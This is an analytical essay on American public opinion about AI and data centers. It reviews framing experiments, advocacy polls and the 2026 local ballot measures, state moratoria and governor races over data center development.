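Some of the industry's allies blamed its critics. Sriram Krishnan, a tech investor and White House adviser on AI, wrote that "doomers," people who warn that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, should look at "what they have helped incite." Other users of X replied that AI executives had issued similar warnings. The reply is fair, because a frightened listener could take the same message from either group. Krishnan's accusation also wrongly treats a warning as a call to violence. One listener's reaction to the warning doesn't affect whether AI threatens humanity.

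Altman was more conciliatory, writing that he sympathized with anti-technology feelings and that "we should de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics." San Francisco's district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, who is prosecuting Moreno-Gama, also criticized "incendiary rhetoric" about AI.

Lubrano worries more about an overreaction. He argues that treating peaceful critics as a security threat could confirm extremists' claims about surveillance and repression and push more people toward violence. AlterNet's *Americans are fighting rapid technological change — with violence* reports that the FBI has promised to prosecute attacks aggressively and that large AI companies are hiring counterterrorism experts. Lubrano told reporters he suspects "we're not off to a great start."

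## Controlled experiments: does framing change opinion about AI?

Reading a few hundred words about AI's harms can make people noticeably more pessimistic about AI within minutes, but it has much less effect on what they want the government to do. These experiments vary the content of the texts, not their rudeness, so they are poor evidence about the effect of insults. No published experiment appears to have tested whether the words "clanker" or "slop" turn anyone against AI.

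### How a frame works

Political scientists often describe an opinion as a weighted sum. A person rates each aspect of a subject and gives each rating a weight, depending on how much that aspect matters to them at the moment:

opinion = (weight 1 × rating 1) + (weight 2 × rating 2) + …

Suppose a woman rates AI's effect on medicine at +4 and its effect on jobs at −4. If each has a weight of 0.5, her overall opinion is 0. An article about layoffs may bring jobs to mind, raising their weight to 0.7 and lowering that of medicine to 0.3. Her overall opinion then drops to −1.6, although her beliefs about medicine and jobs have not changed.

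In the strict sense, a frame changes only the weight people give each consideration, while new information changes how they rate it. Most experiments on AI do both, because an article that stresses a harm usually contains facts that some readers didn't know. Random assignment can show that the article changed opinion, but not whether the framing or the new information was responsible. It also can't show which part of the article had the effect, because if two texts differ in ten ways, the experiment measures the effect of all ten together.

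### Articles for and against AI

In May 2024, researchers at Georgia State University tested whole news articles in a survey of 3,165 American adults. The control group read only a one-sentence definition of AI. The others read the definition and a mock article of just over 400 words. The positive version, "The Benefits of AI: Better Lives for Us All", promised more accurate diagnoses, more efficient work, personalized teaching and better public safety through facial recognition. The negative version covered the same topics and warned, for example, that students might no longer learn to write and would spend more time with devices than with teachers.

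On a seven-point scale, the negative article lowered support for developing AI by 0.67 points, and the positive one raised it by 0.24. Expectations about AI's effect on jobs, health care, public safety, education and quality of life moved a little more (−0.80 and +0.40). If answers typically lie about 1.7 points from the average, a drop of 0.67 would turn a group that was evenly split over AI into one in which about 35% supported it.

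The negative article also made people slightly less trusting of science in general, and more likely to agree that scientists should understand all the potential problems before releasing more AI applications. The positive article changed neither attitude.

The researchers removed people who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, which weakens the comparison with the control group. That group had no article to read, so its hasty members stayed in. If hasty people have different opinions of AI, part of the measured effect comes from their removal. Comparing the two groups of readers with each other mostly avoids this problem, because the same rule applied to both. Their support for developing AI differed by 0.91 points, so the articles clearly affected opinion.

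A single sentence has a much weaker effect. In an earlier experiment, published in 2021, some people read that AI can "make people safer, improve lives, and solve many of the world's problems". Others read that it "brings many dangers, will disrupt lives, and could spell the end of humanity". Support for developing AI was 59% in the first group, 55% in the second and 58% among people who read neither. Some participants also saw pictures of virtual assistants, personal robots or menacing robots from films. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* reports that the pictures made no difference to opinion. This is a little surprising, given how often critics blame films for fear of AI, though most Americans had already seen many menacing robots before the survey.

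The Georgia State researchers think their effects were larger because a full article contains more detail and several arguments. That is likely, but the difference could also be due to timing, since the experiments were three years apart and ChatGPT was released between them. Texts don't always have much influence. In Belgian survey experiments on the government's use of AI, people's existing attitudes to government, privacy and AI mattered more than the information they received.

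### Accounts of AI's environmental impact

Energy use is one of the main complaints about data centers, and one experiment shows how readily beliefs about it change. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, divided 2,142 Americans into a control group and four groups that each read a short text. Two texts said that AI reduces energy use and speeds the shift away from fossil fuels, and the other two said that its energy use rivals that of whole nations. One text of each kind came from a scientist and the other from a journalist.

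People then rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 (negative) to +100 (positive). The control group averaged a slightly favorable 8.5. The positive texts raised the average by 20.5 points and the negative texts lowered it by 29.4, leaving the two groups about 50 points apart.

The negative texts raised support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies by only 5.4 points, less than a fifth of their effect on belief. This result is only narrowly statistically significant. Brodeur and his co-authors had registered their prediction in advance and tested only for a change in that direction, which gave a 0.027 probability of an effect this large arising by chance. A test for a change in either direction would double this to 0.054, just above the usual cutoff of 0.05.

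The table shows the main results of both experiments as percentages of each scale's full length, so they are easier to compare.

| Experiment | Outcome | Positive text | Negative text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Georgia State | Expected effects of AI | +7% | −13% |
| Georgia State | Support for developing AI | +4% | −11% |
| Georgia State | Importance of federal regulation | No significant effect | +4% |
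| Brodeur and colleagues | AI's effect on the environment | +10% | −15% |
| Brodeur and colleagues | Support for environmental regulation | No significant effect | +3% |

Negative articles about AI may have less effect on opinions about regulation because many people already want it. *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* (Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2026) reports that 68% of Americans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. Opinions about regulation also depend on things that an article about AI doesn't change, such as trust in government.

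Negative texts moved beliefs more than positive ones in both experiments. People may pay more attention to threats, or the negative texts may have been better arguments. In the environmental experiment, the positive texts were mainly about making buildings more efficient, while the negative ones were about AI in general. That difference could also explain why the negative texts lowered people's expectations of AI's effect on humanity by 10.5 points, while the positive texts had no clear effect.

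The positive texts had a larger effect when the question matched their subject. They raised support for subsidizing AI-controlled heating and cooling by 15.4 points and shifted preferences toward AI-enabled thermostats, fridges and washing machines. They also made people more willing to pay for a chatbot subscription, although chatbots are unrelated to heating and cooling. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that consumers group very different technologies together as "AI". Luccioni and LaCroix accuse the industry of exploiting this confusion, which benefited the industry here.

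The negative texts lowered people's stated intention to use AI in future by 9.3 points but had no significant effect on their choice of appliances. Stated intentions predict behavior only weakly, and many Americans use chatbots despite a low opinion of AI.

Having a scientist rather than a journalist deliver the message made a significant difference to only one of about 14 outcomes, the preference for an AI-enabled fridge. Even if the source had no effect and the outcomes were independent, there would be about an even chance of at least one such result. An AI executive might have a different effect, given how few people trust the leaders of AI companies.

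### Warnings of extinction and present harms

Some critics of AI companies say that talk of human extinction distracts people from harm AI is already doing, such as biased decisions. Luccioni and LaCroix's case against "F*ck AI" partly relies on this idea. If the critics are right, people who have just read about extinction should be less concerned about present harms than people who haven't, and an experiment can test this.

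*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 participants. Participants saw headlines that depicted AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or stressed its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms. Overall, participants were much more concerned about present harms than about catastrophe.

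With so many participants, a sizable distraction effect would probably have shown up. People can worry about both biased software and extinction, but governments and newspapers have to choose which issues to focus on. A legislature that spends its session on extinction may have no time left for a bill on biased hiring software, even if every voter cares about both. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human, takes the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but considers the effect on funding, expertise and regulators' attention an open question.

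Headlines about extinction are also alarming but not contemptuous. If they raise concern, that helps explain why people fear AI, but not necessarily why they despise it or its users.

### Warnings about jobs

A 2019 survey report by GovAI, a research center on AI governance, found that Americans did not expect labor market disruption from automation to grow over time. Baobao Zhang, one of the report's researchers, then ran three experiments that gave American workers information about the present and future effects of automation on employment. *No Rage Against the Machines* found that the information convinced workers that automation threatened American jobs but did not change their views on welfare, immigration or trade.

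In the experiments of 2024 and 2025, beliefs again changed more than policy preferences, though there was a small effect on support for regulation. One reason for that effect may be that regulating AI is an obvious response to a problem with AI, whereas the connection between a worker's fear of robots and their view on trade is less direct.

These findings partly support the industry figures who blame executives' predictions of mass unemployment for the backlash. Such predictions could well make people more afraid for American jobs. But Zhang did not measure anger at technology companies, and workers may react differently to the warning when it comes from an executive selling AI rather than a professor.

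### Data centers compared with other unwanted buildings

*The Data Center Backlash is Not About Data Centers* (Cole, 2026) describes a University of Virginia experiment that varied the type of facility rather than the argument. The researchers asked 809 American adults how they would feel about a new facility within 10 miles of their home. Each person was randomly assigned to rate only a data center, a distribution warehouse, a nuclear power plant or a landfill, so nobody was directly comparing them.

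Respondents liked the warehouse most and the landfill least. The data center came third, behind the nuclear plant, even though nuclear plants are hard to place. Respondents also expected the data center to benefit their own town less than any other facility would. It was the only facility whose expected benefits grew with distance from home, and they were highest for the country.

The researchers also asked people to write down their thoughts. About a third of those who considered a warehouse mentioned jobs, always favorably. Only 15% of those who considered a data center mentioned jobs, and a fifth of those mentions were skeptical. Each group had only about 200 people, but a gap that large in how often they mentioned jobs is unlikely to be due to chance. People also rated data center developers as the most opportunistic of the four kinds of developer, meaning the most willing to break promises,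 alter facts and hurt the community to get ahead.

The *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (UVA National Security Institute, 2026) concludes that people who judge a data center are actually judging the AI industry. The experiment doesn't establish this. A data center differs from a warehouse in its association with AI, but also in its jobs and its use of electricity and water, and any of these could explain why people like it less. The answers about jobs suggest that many people were considering what the building would do for their town, which is a judgment about the data center itself. A better test would describe the same building to everyone and vary only whether its computers run AI or store bank records.

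The institute has also studied whether companies can win people over with money. To find out what kinds of local investment people would prefer, one experiment randomly assigned them to four conditions and measured their attitudes before and after. Measuring each person twice makes small changes easier to detect, because opinions vary far more between people than they do within one person over ten minutes. But it can also distort the answers, since some people repeat their first answer to seem consistent and others change it because they can guess what the researcher hopes to find.

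In an earlier survey by the institute, UVA National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026), the median person who did not already support a local data center wanted a one-time tax rebate of $10,000 to support one. Paying that to everyone in a median-sized county would cost $240 million. But 22% of non-supporters would accept only payments above $1 million, which looks like a refusal. The offer was also hypothetical. People had no reason to name the lowest figure they would accept, and some might be insulted by a real offer.

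Framing changes only how a project is described, whereas an investment or a rebate changes what residents get from it. If a resident supports a project after the company pays for a new school, the resident has responded to a better deal.

### Message tests by advocacy groups

The same distinction applies to a result from the AI Policy Institute, a nonprofit that polls Americans about advanced AI. In June 2026, it asked 1,007 likely voters about a data center in their community. With no AI-specific rules, 57% would keep it out and 21% would allow it, compared with 38% and 47% when safety guardrails were attached (AI Policy Institute's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* (2026)).

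The 19-point drop isn't a framing effect of the usual kind, because a regulated data center and an unregulated one are different proposals, and a voter can consistently oppose one and accept the other. The institute also doesn't say that it assigned the two versions at random. If the same voters considered both, the contrast may have drawn their attention to the rules, and some of them might have opposed a regulated data center if asked about it alone.

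The announcement overstates the result. It describes 47% support for the regulated data center as "majority support." It also reports that 72% and 77% of the two parties' voters would accept a data center with guardrails. These figures are too high to be consistent with the 47%, and seem to come from a separate question in which voters chose between a data center with guardrails and one without. Voters chose guardrails by 74% to 6%, but someone who wanted no data center could also have chosen them.

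Other questions in the same survey show that support for a policy depends on the alternative offered. 63% of voters preferred a temporary ban on building more powerful AI to no regulation, but only 21% preferred it to a set of required safety measures, according to AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026). The description of the ban was almost identical in both questions. Supporters and opponents of a ban could therefore each cite an accurate figure that favors their position.

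The Rainey Center, a policy organization, used a different method in a May 2026 poll of 1,010 registered voters. It told them that modern data centers recycle water and that many reuse the same water for up to 10 years, then asked whether "knowing this information" changed their view. Of these voters, 37% said it made them more supportive and 6% said less, which the center's *Data Centers* (2026) reports as a 31-point swing in support.

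The 37% figure comes from people's own judgments of whether they had changed their minds, not from a measured change in support. People judge this badly, and the center worded its question in a way that invited them to agree that a reassuring fact had reassured them. People who already support data centers can also say they have become more supportive. Since 29% of the voters had a favorable view to begin with, as few as 8 of the 37 points might have come from anyone else. Some of those people could have moved only from strong to mild opposition, and it's possible that no voter switched from opposing data centers to supporting them.

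The center did ask one question both before and after a set of questions about AI and jobs, which included three reassuring arguments, such as that unemployment had stayed around 4%. Beforehand, 57% of voters were more concerned about AI's risks than excited about its opportunities. Afterwards, 59% were. The difference is within the margin of error, and there was no control group, but reassurance had no visible effect when measured by comparing answers rather than by asking people how their views had changed.

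The poll also gives some evidence on whether people object to data centers because of AI. Sixty percent supported building them to keep email storage free, but fewer did when the purpose was AI. This result fits the University of Virginia's conclusion better than the warehouse comparison does. But the same voters rated a whole list of uses, so they may have been ranking them against one another, and free email storage is an appealing purpose in itself.

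Some organizations that develop messages test them in experiments instead of relying on self-reports. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes research with 8,255 people between December 2022 and August 2024, which combined short interviews, group discussions and survey experiments with a nationally representative sample. But even randomized message tests can mislead if an organization tests many messages and publishes only the winner. Suppose it tests 20 messages that have no effect, and chance typically moves each result by two percentage points. On average, the best of the 20 will still appear to gain almost four points. Testing the winner again on new people would expose the error.

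The advocacy polls can't measure framing effects, but they and a poll from October 2026 suggest that many opponents of data centers would respond to better terms from developers. *Americans open to data centers with guardrails, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that companies could weaken support for statewide moratoriums (temporary halts to new construction) by committing to cover the related electricity costs and reduce the local environmental impact. However, survey respondents tend to assume that such promises will be kept, while residents of a real town would have to believe the developer, and people trust data center developers less than any other builders.

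### Rude language

The experiment that comes closest to testing the effect of hostile language is about nanotechnology. For *The "Nasty Effect"* (2014), Ashley Anderson and colleagues asked 1,183 Americans to read a balanced blog post about nanosilver, a material made of tiny silver particles that kills germs. The post came with comments from other readers, some for the technology and some against. Half the participants saw polite comments, while the other half saw the same points with insults added, such as calling people who disagreed idiots.

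Rude comments did not make people see nanosilver as riskier on average. Their effect depended on how much people already supported nanotechnology. People with little support perceived more risk if they saw the rude comments rather than the polite ones, while strong supporters perceived less.

If insults about AI worked the same way as the rude comments, they would make critics more hostile and enthusiasts more enthusiastic. A national poll might then show no change, which would fit the flat national trend while "slop" and "clanker" were spreading. But it's doubtful that they do, because the rude comments insulted people and "clanker" usually insults a machine. The rude comments are more like the posts in large Reddit forums where supporters and opponents of AI attack one another.

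The finding also needs confirmation. Comparing an effect between two halves of a sample takes about four times as many people as estimating a single average effect with the same precision. Later experiments have mostly measured other effects of rudeness, rather than whether it divides people over a technology. In a 2018 follow-up, Anderson and colleagues found that rude comments could make readers think the news post above them was biased. Rösner, Winter and Krämer reported in 2016 that uncivil comments gave readers more hostile thoughts but did not make them feel more hostile or write ruder comments.

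The closest AI research to this subject is on AI-generated art. In *Artists or art thieves?*, Brewer, Cuddy and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,035 Americans and showed them tweets about image generators. Depending on the group, the tweets presented the output as real art, expressed artists' concerns, expressed artists' outrage or offered competing views. Comparing the concern and outrage groups nearly isolates the effect of tone, but an angry artist tends to make a stronger accusation than a worried one, so the content changes too. Outrage at having one's work copied is also different from contempt for the images AI produces.

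Separating the effect of contempt from the effect of content would take an experiment with four groups. Two would read a mild criticism of AI and two a severe one, and in each pair one version would be polite and the other contemptuous. Comparing the polite and contemptuous versions would measure the effect of contempt, and comparing the mild and severe ones would measure the effect of content. Existing experiments on AI have concentrated on content, so finding that a negative article lowers support for AI doesn't show that insults do too. Insults might even raise support if readers dislike the person being rude.

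### How long effects last and what happens when people hear both sides

The main experiments on AI measured opinion right after people read the material. Research on other subjects suggests that framing effects fade quickly. For *Framing and Deliberation* (2003), James Druckman and Kjersten Nelson had people read articles about campaign finance reform that emphasized either free speech or the influence of special interests. They report that the articles changed opinion at first, but that the effect had disappeared ten days later.

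Repetition might make up for this. Suppose an article lowers support for AI by 0.67 points and the effect halves every week. After four weeks, about 0.04 points remain. If the person reads a similar article every week and each has the same initial effect, the total effect just after each reading rises toward about 1.3 points, twice the effect of reading one article. But the tenth article would probably have less effect than the first, because it would contain little new. An experiment that measures a single reading can't show how much the effect builds up in someone who sees complaints about AI every day.

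Outside experiments, people encounter arguments both for and against AI. Under the weighted-sum model, an article about job losses and one about cancer research should partly cancel out, because each draws attention to a different consideration. If negative texts about AI really are more persuasive, an equal number of positive ones would not fully offset them. Few researchers have tested this for AI, and the Georgia State team calls it a priority for future work.

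Conversation can cancel a framing effect, as competing articles can. Some of Druckman and Nelson's participants discussed the issue in small groups after reading. The framing effect persisted in groups where everyone had read the same version, but disappeared in groups that included readers of both. An insult to AI may therefore have more lasting influence on an anti-AI forum, where few people will defend AI, than at a family dinner.

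Poll questions often include arguments from both sides. The AI Policy Institute gave voters arguments for and against a formal safety review of advanced AI, and 65% supported the review while 19% opposed it. This suggests that most voters support the review even when they are given the objections. But the supporters' argument came first, as it did in the survey's other questions of this type, and no comparison group was given only one side or the objections first.

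The public argument over data centers is a less controlled example. Opposition to them rose in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's surveys while general views of AI held steady. In the environmental experiment, however, one text about energy use also made people more pessimistic about AI's effect on humanity. That effect may have been too brief to show up in national polls, or the people surveyed may have been reacting to a planned data center or a higher bill rather than to anything they had read about AI.

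## The policy record: data center permits, moratoria and ballot measures

Opposition to data centers changed American law in 2026, mostly at the local level. Arria (2026) reported in *The GOP Wasn't the Only Midterms Loser* that more than 500 jurisdictions had approved bans or moratoriums before the November elections. New York and Texas also paused permits, and supporters of limits won 46 of the year's first 47 local ballot votes. Opponents complained mainly about electricity bills, water, noise and tax breaks. Contempt for AI may have added to the anger, but there is little sign that it decided the outcomes.

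### How opinion of data centers changed

In late 2025 Americans were roughly neutral on data centers. That November YouGov asked 1,000 of them whether they would support or oppose four kinds of large facility in their area. Stephen Ansolabehere, the Harvard political scientist who designed the survey, converted the answers to a scale from 0 (strong opposition) to 1 (strong support). Data centers scored 0.51, below warehouses (0.61) and car factories (0.57) but above petrochemical plants (0.37) (Salata Institute, *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices*, 2026). *The tech industry's political maze on AI data centers* (Bordelon and Miller, 2026) reported a similar result from a Politico poll, in which most voters were indifferent or mildly positive about having a data center nearby.

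The Annenberg Public Policy Center found less support in February and March 2026, when 49% of adults opposed new data centers in their area and 21% supported them. In its next survey, from June 16 to July 19, opposition rose to 61% and support fell to 14%. In that survey, 44% of all adults were strongly opposed.

The score of 0.51 and the figure of 49% opposed measure different things, and the surveys used different samples. The summer survey can be roughly converted to a score by counting strong opposition as 0, mild opposition as 0.25, a neutral answer as 0.5 and support as between 0.75 and 1. Annenberg's respondents then average about 0.3, which is lower than the petrochemical plant's score in November. Some of the difference from 0.51 may be due to the wording or to YouGov's use of an opt-in panel, so it may not all reflect a change of opinion.

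Comparing results from different pollsters is risky, even within the same season. Gallup found that seven in ten Americans opposed a local data center in the spring of 2026, about 20 points more than Annenberg found. Part of the gap may come from Annenberg offering a neutral option, which a quarter of its respondents chose in the summer. The best evidence that opposition has grown is therefore the 12-point rise in Annenberg's own surveys.

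Views of AI in general did not change over the same months. In the spring, 42% expected AI to affect the country negatively, and in the summer 39% did, a difference that could be due to chance. Demand for more regulation of AI also held steady. If growing contempt for AI had caused the rise in opposition to data centers, opinion of AI should have worsened too.

People who already disliked AI may still have begun to connect it with data centers that spring. Opposition was highest among adults under 30 (70%) and Democrats (69%), two groups that are also among the most negative about AI. But 54% of Republicans were also opposed, and heavy AI users were as likely to object as light users.

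The state pauses can't explain much of the rise, because most of the summer survey took place before New York acted and all of it before Texas did. News of local fights may have contributed. In April, voters in Port Washington, Wisconsin, passed an anti-data-center referendum, the first in the country according to *Wisconsin city passes nation’s first anti-data-center referendum* (Katzenberger, 2026). In June, Monterey Park, California, voted on a permanent ban on data centers.

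### A local fight in Wilmington, Ohio

The dispute in Wilmington began when a developer proposed a $6 billion data center on land zoned for rural housing. The developer needed the city to rezone four parcels for light industry. Ohio law generally requires a public hearing before a city changes its zoning, which gives residents a chance to object but no veto. The city approved the rezoning.

Opponents then used a petition to force a public vote. Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026* records that Wilmington Residents for Responsible Development needed 1,122 valid signatures, equal to 35% of the votes cast in the city in the last election for governor. On March 20, the group filed 1,529 signatures, equal to almost half of the roughly 3,200 votes cast in that election. On November 3, voters rejected the rezoning of all four parcels. The developer would have to persuade the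 city to try again or find other land.

The group's name refers to responsible development and doesn't mention AI. Campaigns in Arizona and for a statewide ban in Ohio also used the phrase "Responsible Development", and another Arizona group called itself Marana Citizens for Ethical and Transparent Government. These names are much milder than "clanker", but they are meant to appeal to neighbors who have no quarrel with technology, so they may conceal stronger feelings among the organizers.

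In Mason, Michigan, the Associated Press photographed a married couple holding yard signs that read "No Data Center", almost the same words as on the note left at the Indianapolis councilman's home after the shooting. The slogan is therefore a poor guide to how hostile the person using it is.

Mason's dispute also shows that a petition can change the law without a public vote. The city had passed an ordinance to regulate data centers, and opponents who thought it too weak submitted 700 signatures to overturn it. The council repealed it 4–2 instead of sending it to the ballot. Mayor Russell Whipple said waiting for a public vote would have suspended the ordinance for five months, whereas after a repeal the council could pass a new one at its next meeting.

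### New York's one-year pause

New York's legislature passed a moratorium bill on June 4, 2026, by 44 votes to 16 in the Senate and 102 to 39 in the Assembly (Best Law Firms, *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium*). The bill would have paused state permits for one year for new data centers with a peak demand of 20 megawatts or more (Davis Polk, *New York State enacts data center moratorium*, 2026). Governor Kathy Hochul's office called the bill complex and said it needed more work, and on July 14 she signed an executive order instead.

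The order is narrower than the bill. It covers data centers of more than 50 megawatts, according to DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026). For up to a year, the state's environmental department will not issue them discretionary permits unless it had already deemed the application complete. Meanwhile, officials will study how data centers affect energy, water and air, and write standards for new ones. The pause will end once the standards are final, according to the governor's press release, *First Statewide Moratorium on New Hyperscale Data Centers* (WebWire).

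The order probably stopped little construction at first. New York had not attracted the largest data centers, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *New York to impose the country's first statewide moratorium on data centers* (2026). But by May 2026, developers had asked to connect nearly 12 gigawatts of data centers to the state's grid, most of them not yet built, and more than 8 gigawatts had joined the queue in 2025.

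Hochul gave utility bills, water and noise as her reasons. State Senator Kristen Gonzalez, who sponsored the bill, was more combative: "If Big Tech is coming onto our turf, it should be on our terms." But Gonzalez was still demanding better terms, and Hochul's order is consistent with that demand. Hochul told the state's development agency to help towns negotiate payments and local jobs from developers, and said she would seek to repeal sales tax exemptions for massive data centers. The same press release praises her program to advance AI research.

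Hochul was also running for reelection, and her party wanted to show voters that it would act on high bills. Her Republican opponent, Bruce Blakeman, argued that local governments should be free to make deals with technology companies. Maine's Democratic governor, Janet Mills, vetoed a similar moratorium on roughly those grounds, because it would have blocked a data center in a town that had struggled since its mill closed.

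### The pause in Texas

Texas had courted the industry. In June 2026 its Republican governor, Greg Abbott, told regulators to keep the cost of grid upgrades for data centers off household bills, according to Texas Scorecard's *Abbott Directs Regulators To Make Data Centers Pay Their Own Infrastructure Costs*. On August 3 he ordered an audit of all data centers seeking a grid connection and said that none could move forward until it was complete. According to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026), the grid operator, ERCOT, had requests for more than 474 gigawatts, over five times the state's record peak demand. About 90% of the new requests came from data centers.

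Abbott told regulators to ask about each project's tax breaks, power, water, owners and steps to protect neighbors from noise, light and traffic. He also had the state's environmental agency stop approving permits related to data centers.

About 300 large data centers faced possible delays from the pause, but many other projects fell outside it, according to KUT's *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026). Cobler reported in *Data center audit lacks specifics* (2026) that industry leaders were eager to support the audit, which made policy watchers doubt that it would do much to curb growth. Companies with serious projects might well welcome an audit that removed speculative ones from the queue.

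The pause was also short. The environmental agency resumed its reviews in mid-November, about two weeks after Abbott lost reelection (Foxhall, 2026, *Texas officials resume environmental permits for data centers*). By then, ERCOT had finished the audit and the agency had approved a major permit for SpaceX, according to Focal News' *Texas Resumes Data Center Permits After Abbott's Pause* (2026). Abbott's successor, Gina Hinojosa, has pledged a new moratorium when she takes office in January.

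Election pressure is the most likely explanation for the timing of Abbott's order. Hinojosa had been calling on him to impose a moratorium, and he ordered something close to one three months before the election. But 474 gigawatts of requests would have been a problem for any governor, and Abbott had already raised concerns about costs in June.

### What voters decided in November

Voters favored limits on data centers in 40 of 41 local measures on November 3, according to *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026). They had done the same in all six local votes earlier in the year, for a total of 46 of 47. Three more votes were due in December, two in Clarksville, Arkansas, and one in Mandan, North Dakota.

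The advocacy group More Perfect Union gives a different total, but its figures are inconsistent. Slade, Stockton and colleagues (2026), in *The Midterms’ Biggest Loser is a Political Lesson*, write that 44 of 47 measures passed, but also that all but one passed and that eight were still being counted. They also call all 47 measures moratoriums, although most were not. Bonatesta's count is more reliable because it gives the outcome for each type of measure.

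Voters approved 27 measures that limited or opposed data centers and rejected 13 that would have helped or endorsed them. Some reports wrongly counted all 40 as restrictions that voters approved.

| What the measure would do | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ban all data centers | 5 | Passed |
| Ban large data centers, or nearly all of them | 12 | Passed |
| Impose a six-month moratorium | 3 | Passed |
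| Apply zoning rules | 2 | Passed |
| Require voter approval for large projects | 2 | Passed |
| Require financial guarantees from developers seeking tax breaks | 1 | Passed |
| Express opposition, without legal force | 2 | Passed |
| Express support, without legal force | 7 | Failed |
| Allow data centers on particular land | 5 | Failed |
| Keep a village's terms for talks with a developer | 1 | Failed |
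| Require a review of certain developments | 1 | Failed |

The only exception is Harwood, North Dakota, in the last row. Of the 40 results that favored limits, 31 had legal force. The measures were in ten states, with 21 in Ohio.

Slade and colleagues calculate that 77% of the 265,967 votes cast on local measures were for restrictions. Monterey Park's June ban passed 86% to 14% and stopped at least one project that was nearly ready to build, according to CP&DR's *June 2, 2026 Ballot Measure Results*. Republican areas voted for limits too. Canary Media's *Data centers are on the ballot in 2026* reports that Port Washington's measure won 66% of the vote in a county that has backed Republicans for more than 20 years.

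Still, these results don't represent the country. About 266,000 votes is a tiny fraction of the national electorate, and many of the measures reached the ballot because local opponents organized to put them there. A town where most people welcomed a data center would have had little reason to vote on one. Opponents in two Missouri cities failed to get a vote. In Joplin, they submitted about 2,800 of the roughly 5,000 signatures they needed, and in Independence, a judge ruled that the city's tax incentives for a data center were not subject to a referendum.

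An October poll by Bowling Green State University is a better guide to opinion beyond these towns. In it, 71% of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on new data centers (cited in Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*).

A vote for limits also doesn't always stop a project. Port Washington's measure requires voter approval before the city creates any special tax district worth $10 million or more, which cities use to subsidize development. It applies only to future projects, so the data center campus that provoked it could go ahead.

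### The races for governor

Democrats won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia from Republicans, and ABC News reports that all three winners had taken hard lines on data centers. Hinojosa promised an immediate moratorium in Texas, and Keisha Lance Bottoms called for a pause in Georgia. Data centers were also central to Ohio's Senate race, where Democrat Sherrod Brown called Jon Husted "the face of data centers" and went on to defeat him.

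Democrats did very well everywhere that year, whether or not data centers were an issue. By November 5 they had gained a net 262 seats in state legislatures and increased their numbers in 54 chambers, while Republicans had not gained in any. Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, cautions that statewide campaigns rarely turn on a single issue and lists other issues that worried voters, including grocery prices and immigration raids.

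The winners' positions also don't show whether supporting restrictions on data centers helped candidates win. Of 34 winning candidates for governor, 32 supported stronger regulation of data centers and 12 supported bans or moratoriums. When nearly every winner holds a position, many losers probably held it too. Abbott had ordered a pause and lost. In Wisconsin, the Democrat David Crowley at first opposed a moratorium but came to support one under pressure from his Republican opponent. Slade and colleagues count at least 47 winning candidates for Congress who supported a federal moratorium, but without the number of supporters who lost, this doesn't show that the position helped.

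An issue that few voters rank first can still decide a close race. If one voter in a hundred switches from the Republican to the Democrat because of data centers, the gap changes by two points, which is enough to reverse a one-point defeat but not a ten-point one. Clayton Tucker, who became the first Democrat elected as Texas agriculture commissioner since 1986, called his pledge to fight data centers critical to his victory. The pledge may have swayed ranchers facing a drought, but winning candidates often credit their own platforms.

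Elections to Georgia's Public Service Commission are somewhat better evidence, because the commission regulates utilities and voters angry about electricity prices had a direct reason to replace its members. Democrats won two of the five seats in special elections in 2025, when the effect of data centers on bills was a major issue. They won a third in 2026, which gave them control for the first time since 1996. But Democrats also did well in other races in both years, and bills can rise for reasons unrelated to data centers.

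The data center issue probably helped Democrats in these states and may have mattered in the closest contests, but the available evidence doesn't support attributing the whole result to it. The local ballot measures are much clearer evidence of how voters view data centers, because people could vote against a data center without also voting for a party.

### What opponents want to stop

Expected quality of life may matter more to support for data centers than electricity bills, the best-known complaint. In Ansolabehere's survey, 66% of respondents thought a data center would raise electricity prices. People who expected it to lower prices were 36 points more likely to support one than people who expected it to raise them. That gap fell by about half once he accounted for their expectations about pollution, jobs, growth and quality of life in their community. Expected quality of life was nearly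 three times as important as any other factor.

That result is less informative than it seems, because "quality of life" can cover noise, traffic, views and almost anything else, and someone who already dislikes a project may say it would make the town worse. It still suggests a company can't expect to win over a town just by promising to hold down residents' bills.

Opposition to data centers over water crosses party lines. *Here's all the ways that data center controversies have transformed the midterm* (Levy, 2026) describes conservative ranchers and farmers who have joined environmental groups in opposing data centers. In New Mexico, an environmental group is challenging well permits for Project Jupiter, a $165 billion complex that Oracle and OpenAI are building. Samantha Barncastle Salopek, a Republican candidate for the county commission and a water lawyer from a family of pecan farmers,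 told the Associated Press that farmers there fear for their water rights.

Tax breaks cause a different kind of anger, because people can resent a subsidy even if the building does them no harm. Ruddock cites an estimate that Texas' sales tax exemption for data centers will cost the state nearly $3.3 billion. Matthew Rodriguez, an organizer in El Paso, told her that rural voters saw the same politicians closing schools for lack of money and "giving billions to data centers". This anger targets companies and officials, but it also concerns a real sum of money. Several of the year's measures address the money directly, including Port Washington's and the one in Perry, Ohio, that requires financial guarantees.

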